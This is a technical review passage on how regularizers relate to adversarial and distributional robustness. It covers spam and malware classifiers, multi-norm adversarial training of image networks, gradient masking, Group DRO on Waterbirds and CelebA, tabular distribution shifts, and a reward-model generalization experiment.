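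This recipe did not carry over to a deep network on CIFAR-10. Faghri and colleagues trained the network with TRADES, a method that penalizes differences between its predictions on original and attacked images. Unlike the linear models, the network became less robust as the penalty weakened. It was also most robust to attacks of a given size when they trained it on attacks of that size. They suggest that a weaker penalty might work with a larger network and longer training, but they did not show this.

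### Spam and malware

Security researchers have long advised spreading a spam or malware classifier's weights evenly, so that an attacker would have to change many features. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of a decade of research on attacks against machine learning, this advice was only a heuristic until the link between regularization and robustness gave it a formal basis.

Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on linear support vector machines with different penalties. Their spam filter recorded which of 200 informative words an email contained, and the attacker could add or remove words. Their malware detector counted 114 keywords in PDF files, each standing for an action such as opening an embedded document. The attacker could only add keywords to these files, because removing them might break the file. For each task, they trained on 500 examples and attacked the malicious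 ones among 500 others, using full knowledge of the weights.

As the pairing of norms predicts, the classifier with the ℓ∞ penalty lost performance most slowly on both tasks as the number of changed features grew. Demontis and colleagues chose the penalty strengths with a score that rose with accuracy, the evenness of the weights and the number of zero weights, so the experiment does not show how the penalties compare when tuned for accuracy alone.

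An ℓ∞ penalty produces few zero weights, which makes it unattractive for phones and other small devices, where each feature in use costs memory and computation. As a compromise, Demontis and colleagues propose an octagonal penalty,

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

where ρ is between 0 and 1. By the rule for sums of penalties, the implied adversary can make a small change to every feature and a further change concentrated on one. In the tests, this penalty produced many more zeros than the ℓ∞ penalty and still gave reasonable protection.

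The malware test also showed a mismatch that no choice of norm can remove. Demontis and colleagues measured the evenness of the weights as the ratio of their average absolute value to their largest. On the PDF files, the octagonal classifier had less even weights than the standard support vector machine but was more secure. They attribute this to the attacker being unable to remove keywords. Suppose two keywords have weights of 5 and −1, and higher scores indicate malware. An attacker who can only add keywords can lower the score only by adding the second, which lowers it by 1, although the ℓ∞ norm of the weights is 5. A norm penalty treats increases and decreases alike, so it also guards against changes this attacker cannot make.

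Attackers also alter malicious examples but not legitimate ones. *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) applies Katsumata and Takeda's result that giving each class its own perturbation size amounts to giving its errors a different weight. Changing the weights can move the boundary further from the malicious examples, but Russu warns that the classifier may then reject more legitimate ones.

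For nonlinear kernel classifiers, Russu argues that the kernel matters more than the penalty. Some of these classifiers label an input as malicious only if it resembles known malware, so an attacker can evade them with a file unlike anything in the training data. Russu therefore prefers classifiers whose boundary encloses the legitimate examples, so that unfamiliar files count as malicious. Russu recommends a kernel based on ℓ1 distance when the attacker changes few features, and the Gaussian kernel, which uses ℓ2 distance, when the attacker changes many.

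The derivation behind this recommendation has two errors. It applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, where it does not hold, and it does not account for the negative coefficients of legitimate training examples, which reverse the inequality. The support for the recommendation is therefore experimental. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* reports that tests on spam and PDF malware agreed with the same analysis.

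### Neural networks trained against one norm

Yan and colleagues tested how well a network resists attacks in a norm it was not trained against. They trained a small convolutional network, PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 images with color values between 0 and 1. The attacks could change each value by up to 8/255 (ℓ∞), change the whole image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5 (ℓ2), or make absolute changes that sum to at most 12 (ℓ1). The table gives the results for training with SGD. The last column counts only images classified correctly under all three attacks.

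| Attacks used in training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| ℓ2 | 87.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| ℓ1 | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 79.2% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave the best accuracy under those attacks and by far the worst under ℓ1 attacks. A linear model shows why this can happen. If it withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255, it is guaranteed to withstand ℓ1 changes only up to 8/255, about 1/380 of the test limit of 12. Conversely, if it withstands every ℓ1 change up to 12, it is guaranteed to withstand ℓ∞ changes only up to 12/3,072, or about one brightness level out of 255.

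Joint training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks avoided most of this loss. Compared with training on each attack alone, it reduced accuracy by 5 points under ℓ∞ attacks and by about 1 point under ℓ1 attacks. Each training batch used only one type of attack, so joint training added little time. On a larger network, it took 52.0 hours, compared with 51.8 for ℓ∞ alone.

Joint training also nearly matched ℓ2 training under ℓ2 attacks, although it used no ℓ2 attacks. A linear model that withstands both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attacks also withstands every ℓ2 change up to √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, because ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞. This is more than the test limit of 0.5. A network is not linear, but the same reasoning may explain much of the result.

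The optimizer mattered much less than the choice of training attacks. The next table compares four optimizers on WRN-34-10, a larger convolutional network.

| Optimizer | ℓ∞ training: under ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ training: under ℓ1 | Joint training: under all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 44.1% | 8.0% | 37.7% |
| AdamW | 42.5% | 4.4% | 37.2% |
| Muon | 46.7% | 4.9% | 37.9% |
| SAM | 46.1% | 10.4% | 40.6% |

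In linear classifiers, Adam's bias favors resistance to ℓ1 changes. On this network, AdamW had the lowest accuracy of the four optimizers under ℓ1 attacks, but on PreActResNet-18 it was slightly more accurate than SGD, at 10.1 per cent against 8.1 per cent. An optimizer's bias in linear models is therefore a poor guide to how an adversarially trained network behaves under attack.

Vision transformers were an exception to the collapse. After ℓ∞ training with SGD, the transformer ViT-B kept 32.6 per cent accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, slightly more than its 31.0 per cent under ℓ∞ attacks. Joint training raised its accuracy under all three attacks only from 28.1 to 29.6 per cent. The accuracy lost to a mismatch thus depends on the architecture as well as the norms. However, ViT-B was less accurate than the convolutional networks under the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained to resist.

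These figures come from the version of each network that performed best under ℓ∞ attacks during training. Later versions can be much less accurate under attack. On an even larger convolutional network, accuracy under ℓ1 attacks reached 47.7 per cent during joint training with Muon but ended at 11.1 per cent. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an SGD-trained network under all three attacks fell from 20.2 to 7.8 per cent.

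Training against all three norms would still leave out other kinds of attack. Faghri and colleagues tested leading CIFAR-10 defenses from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, against attacks that limit the size of each Fourier coefficient of the change to the image. Models trained only to handle common image corruptions withstood attacks about as large as models trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks did. When the limit rose to 20/255, the models lost nearly all their accuracy, although the changes to the images were still visually small.

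### Ordinary regularization compared with adversarial training

How well a regularizer protects a neural network against input attacks seems to depend on how closely its implied adversary resembles those attacks. The gradient penalty, whose adversary changes the input, came close to matching adversarial training's accuracy under attack on ImageNet. SAM, whose adversary changes the weights, reached about half of adversarial training's accuracy on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing, whose adversary changes the labels, reached almost none of that accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10. These experiments used different networks and attack sizes, so the three gaps are only roughly comparable, but their order fits the theory.

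A developer can combine the two approaches. Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that the choice of regularization matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, and Yan and colleagues' results with SAM are consistent with this. In the joint training of WRN-34-10, replacing SGD with SAM raised accuracy under all three attacks by 2.9 points but made training take longer.

### Telling robustness from hidden gradients

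A model can seem robust because the attack used to test it is weak. Faghri and colleagues caution that this is more likely with alternatives to adversarial training. A formula gives the safe radius of a linear classifier, but for most networks testers have to search for input changes that cause errors, usually by following the gradient.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 can defeat an attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, without making the network more robust. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the decision boundary does not move. But if the correct class led by 5, it now leads by 500, and the gradient shrinks to roughly e⁻⁵⁰⁰. Standard computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. An attack that uses the differences between scores instead of the loss avoids the problem.

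An early defense called distillation had a similar weakness. It trains a network on the softened class probabilities that another network produces. *Wild Patterns* reports that attackers broke distillation with surrogate classifiers. The attacker trains a separate model to imitate the target, uses that model's gradients instead of the target's to find damaging input changes, and applies those changes to the target.

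Surrogates also work on models that have no useful gradients. A random forest combines many decision trees, and its output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack on it would fail whether or not the forest is secure. Russu labels the training data with the forest's own predictions, trains a support vector machine on these labels, and uses the support vector machine's gradients to attack the forest.

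*Wild Patterns* also calls it a misconception that an attacker should look for the smallest change that works. A spammer may use the whole budget to make the filter as confident as possible that a message is legitimate. Such a change is more likely to work on a filter the spammer knows only through a surrogate. A test that stops as soon as the prediction flips can therefore underestimate this attack.

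Testers can also check an attack by raising its size limit. When the limit is large enough for the attacker to replace an image with one from another class, accuracy should fall to zero. If it does not, the attack is failing. Adding more types of attack can never raise the share of images that survive all of them. Yet in one entry, for the final version of ViT-B after ℓ∞ training with SGD, Yan and colleagues list 26.2 per cent accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 27.7 per cent under all three attacks together, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

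## Natural distribution shifts and weak subgroups

Most changes in the data a model receives happen without an attacker, for example when a service opens in a new country or annotators get careless. A regularizer guarantees protection against such a shift only if its implied adversary could have caused it.

| Shift | Adversary that could cause it | Adversary that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change, as with a new scanner | one that moves inputs, if its radius is large enough | one that reweights examples or changes labels |
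| Group proportions change, as when more patients are elderly | one that reweights examples or groups | those of dropout and label smoothing |
| Labels become noisier, as when clerks record outcomes carelessly | one that flips labels | one that only changes inputs |
| The relation between input and label changes, as when a symptom comes to indicate a different disease | one that reweights, if the training data already contain cases of the new relation, or one that can flip many labels | one that makes small changes to the inputs or flips few labels |

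A Wasserstein adversary can imitate a change in group proportions by moving examples from one group to another, but the distance each example moves counts against its budget. If two groups lie 5 units apart, raising one group's share from 10 to 20 per cent takes an average move of 0.5 units. Real shifts also tend to mix the four kinds.

### A spurious feature that reverses

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Suppose a linear model distinguishes waterbirds (+1) from landbirds (−1) using two features. The bird's shape is always 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The background is 2 for water and −2 for land, and it matches the bird in 90 per cent of the training images. When the model is deployed, the background matches in only 10 per cent of images.

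Least squares without a penalty puts all the weight on shape and makes no mistakes before or after the reversal. Adding a ridge penalty to the average squared error changes this.

| Penalty strength | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 90% | 10% |

Splitting the score between the shape and the background makes the weight vector shorter. The background's values are twice as large as the shape's, so it needs only half the weight to contribute the same amount to the score. Above a regularization strength of about 0.65, the background determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree.

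The ridge adversary cannot cause the reversal. At a penalty strength of 1, its implied radius is a root mean square move of 0.94 per image. Changing a water background to land takes a move of 4, so the adversary can do this to at most 5.5 per cent of the images. The reversal requires changing 80 per cent, which takes a radius of 3.58. No penalty strength is enough, because the implied radius never exceeds 1.89 on these data. An adversary that can move each image by less than 2 cannot change any background to the other type.

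Reweighting the training data could produce the reversal, because a tenth of the images already show birds on the wrong background. This would require a chi-squared radius of 7.1, compared with 0.11 for doubling the weight of a group that makes up a tenth of the data. If every training background matched its bird, no reweighting could produce the reversal.

The choice of norm also matters. If the background took the values 1 and −1, ridge would still give it some weight, but the lasso would give it none at any strength. With the values 2 and −2, the lasso would use it too. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found the same pattern for adversarial training in linear regression. Training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks increased the weight on spurious features, because using more features forces the attacker to spread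 a fixed budget over them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so this benefit remains only if the spurious features have a larger scale.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks. The classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, and more so after ℓ2 training than after ℓ∞ training. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identified exceptions in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They trained one linear classifier, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious link when it is moderately strong, but when it is very strong, they do so only if the genuine feature separates the classes more easily. They confirmed this with standard adversarial training, but on synthetic data, so it is unclear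 how often real images meet these conditions.

### Which shifts occur in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on census and traffic data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. They split the loss of accuracy into the parts due to different inputs and to a changed relation between input and label. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test populations. In 87 per cent of these pairs, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the loss. The researchers suspect that the data often lack relevant variables that differ between places, such as local economic conditions.

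The table shows five of their settings. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy on the original population predicts its accuracy on the new one, where 1 is a perfect linear fit.

| Shift and task | Loss of accuracy | Share due to changed relation | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico, income | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| New York to Bogotá, length of taxi rides | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
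| California to Oregon, severity of accidents | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York State, 2010 to 2017, health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians, income | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The last shift is artificial, since Liu, Wang and colleagues resampled the data by age to create a large change in inputs.

They compared 22 methods, including five forms of DRO, and tried 200 settings of each method for every shift. When they chose the settings on data from the original population, the DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven shifts and fell behind in the other four. In the Puerto Rico case, choosing the settings on data from the new population improved DRO markedly. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes DRO methods as ineffective on real tabular shifts, which is stronger than these results support.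 The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of DRO, because the DRO methods used neural networks while many of their competitors used ensembles of decision trees, which generally suit tabular data better. But the tree ensembles lost about as much accuracy under shift as other methods, so their advantage seems to come from fitting the original population better.

Adding English proficiency, which the original table did not include, helped far more. This variable affects income differently in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish. Including it reduced one tree ensemble's accuracy loss from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but brought no significant improvement when the new population was South Dakota. Adding 250 labeled examples from Puerto Rico also helped, especially when they came from the occupations and education levels where the relation had changed most.

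Newer models still perform worse under distribution shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained networks that read a table of labeled examples and predict new rows without further training. On three datasets from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift. Models that ranked examples better on the original population also tended to do so on the new one.

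Loza and colleagues attribute the drop on a dataset about home loan repayment to a change in the proportion of positive labels. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a change in this proportion does not affect their measure's expected score if the positive and negative examples are each still typical of the original population.

### Image benchmarks

In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed judging image classifiers by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. This prevents a model from seeming robust merely because it is accurate everywhere. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the same name for a different measure, accuracy under shift divided by ordinary accuracy. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model falls from 80 to 60 per cent and another from 60 to 46 per cent.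 The second has the higher ratio, 0.77 against 0.75. But if models with 80 per cent ordinary accuracy usually reach 55 per cent under the shift, and those with 60 per cent usually reach 48, the first model is 5 points better than expected and the second is 2 points worse.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually increases the strength of shifts such as snow or a cartoon style. For some shifts, the ranking of models changes as the strength increases, so a result at one strength may not hold at another. Larger models tended to be more robust, partly because they were more accurate to begin with. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that older benchmarks, built to differ from ImageNet, have become easier for models trained on huge collections of web images. One likely reason is that these collections already contain similar images. If so, a high score is evidence of broad training data, not of protection from a regularizer.

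### Group DRO in large networks

Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss among the known groups. This covers every change in group proportions, because the loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of their losses. In the bird example, the groups would be the four combinations of bird and background.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that Group DRO alone does not protect rare groups when the network is large enough to fit all its training data. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, the adversary can barely raise it by reweighting the groups, so ordinary training and Group DRO have the same solutions. But the network may have learned general patterns for the common groups and memorized the training examples from the rare ones, in which case it fails on new examples from the rare groups.

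They tested image classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on land or water backgrounds, and on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Regularization | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, Group DRO |
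|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. It kept the networks from fitting every training image, so with ordinary training they lost accuracy on the rare groups. Group DRO protected those groups. On Waterbirds, the penalty without Group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 39 points, although average accuracy was still 95.7 per cent. A strong penalty has the same effect in the linear example.

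The penalty therefore does not help Group DRO through the adversary it implies. Sagawa and colleagues also found that a stronger ℓ2 penalty did not help a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, while early stopping raised its worst-group accuracy under Group DRO from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent. Even under strong regularization, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding a constant divided by the square root of the group's size to each group's loss. The addition is about eight times as large for a group of 56 images as for one of 3,498.

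*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) supports the explanation by proving that, in very wide networks with a small ℓ2 penalty, reweighting methods such as Group DRO give results close to those of ordinary training. The penalty makes a difference only when it is large enough to significantly worsen the fit to the training data. *STaR-DRO* (2026) repeats the advice for fine-tuning, recommending a weight decay of about 0.05 to 0.15 and a period of ordinary training before group reweighting begins.

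Group DRO can also be started too late. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied it to classifiers that had already finished training, and their losses were often so low that the weights hardly changed. Group DRO still usually did better than DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups. In a comparison table in *SAGE* (2026), DFR reaches 92.9 per cent on the worst Waterbirds group and Group DRO reaches 89.9 per cent, but the two are within a point of each other on CelebA.

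Unlike these methods, JTT needs no group labels in training. It gives extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. According to *SAGE*, it reaches 81.1 per cent accuracy on the worst CelebA group when developers use group labels to choose its settings, but only 40.6 per cent when they don't.

Hanselle and colleagues found a smaller advantage for Group DRO on Waterbirds, using the usual weight decay and training for 300 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy on the worst group was 76.6 per cent with ordinary training, 80.6 per cent with a fixed reweighting of the groups, and 79.7 to 81.4 per cent with Group DRO, depending on the algorithm. Choosing an earlier version of the network added at most 1.4 points, but they saved no versions from before epoch 50. The lowest Group DRO figure came from an algorithm that computes the worst group separately in each batch of 128 images.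 About a fifth of the batches contain no image from the smallest group, and in those batches the algorithm protects the wrong group.

### Choosing among regularizers

Hanselle and colleagues also compared regularizers on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, which they divided into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. They trained the networks on clean images. The corruptions are artificial, but they resemble faults that cameras and software produce. The table shows the average error on corrupted images for each type of validation image they used to choose the settings.

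| Method | Clean images | The other three groups of corruptions | The same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Input noise | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ2) | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Reweighting examples (KL) | 26.0% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Label smoothing | 25.8% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Single method chosen by validation | 24.4% | 16.7% | 14.0% |
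| Combination chosen by validation | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

The ranking broadly fits the implied adversaries. Corruption changes the inputs, and the method whose implied adversary also changes inputs did best. Reweighting examples and softening labels helped little.

The corruptions can lie outside that adversary's perturbation set. The largest radius in the search was about 0.69 in the network's input units, while changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.05 gives a change of length 2.8. But random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same length, so defending against a short adversarial change can also protect against much longer noise. This reasoning does not cover coordinated changes to the whole image. Adversarial training reduced the error for 15 kinds of corruption but raised it by 6.2 points for altered contrast and by 2.6 points for fog.

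Accuracy on clean validation images was a poor basis for choosing a method. Choosing the single method with the highest accuracy on clean images would have given an error of 24.4 per cent, while adversarial training would have given 19.5 per cent. The problem was worst for noise. Across three runs, combinations chosen on clean images had errors of 36 to 49 per cent on noisy images, compared with 20 to 24 per cent for those chosen on the other corruptions.

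Combining methods helped. When Hanselle and colleagues tuned every combination on clean images, adversarial training with Mixup and label smoothing had the lowest error, 15.7 per cent, and adding more methods did not lower it. The best choice also depended on whether the measure was accuracy or calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Label smoothing alone did little for accuracy, but methods that change labels or reweight examples appeared more often in the best-calibrated combinations.

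In an experiment on reward models, a small network learned from about 30,000 comparisons of which of two responses was more helpful, and was then tested on comparisons of which was more harmless. This changes the relation between input and label, because complying with a dangerous request may be helpful but not harmless. Ordinary training gave an error of 49.0 per cent, barely better than guessing. With settings chosen on helpfulness data, input noise reduced the error to 38.8 per cent and adversarial training reduced it to 40.1 per cent, while reweighting examples did not help.

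The noise was very strong, between 0.35 and 6 times the typical distance between two training inputs. Its benefit may therefore come from making the network rely on broad trends in the data rather than from protecting it against small changes. The network was also built on top of a frozen model that had already trained on data from the same collection, so the shift affected only part of the system.

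Choosing among methods using helpfulness data again gave poor results. The single method that did best on helpfulness had an error of 48.0 per cent on harmlessness, and the best combination had an error of 47.4 per cent. Choosing on half of the harmlessness data reduced these errors to 38.6 and 32.1 per cent. However, that half contains about 21,000 labeled comparisons, and a developer who had them could also train on them directly, which the experiment did not test.
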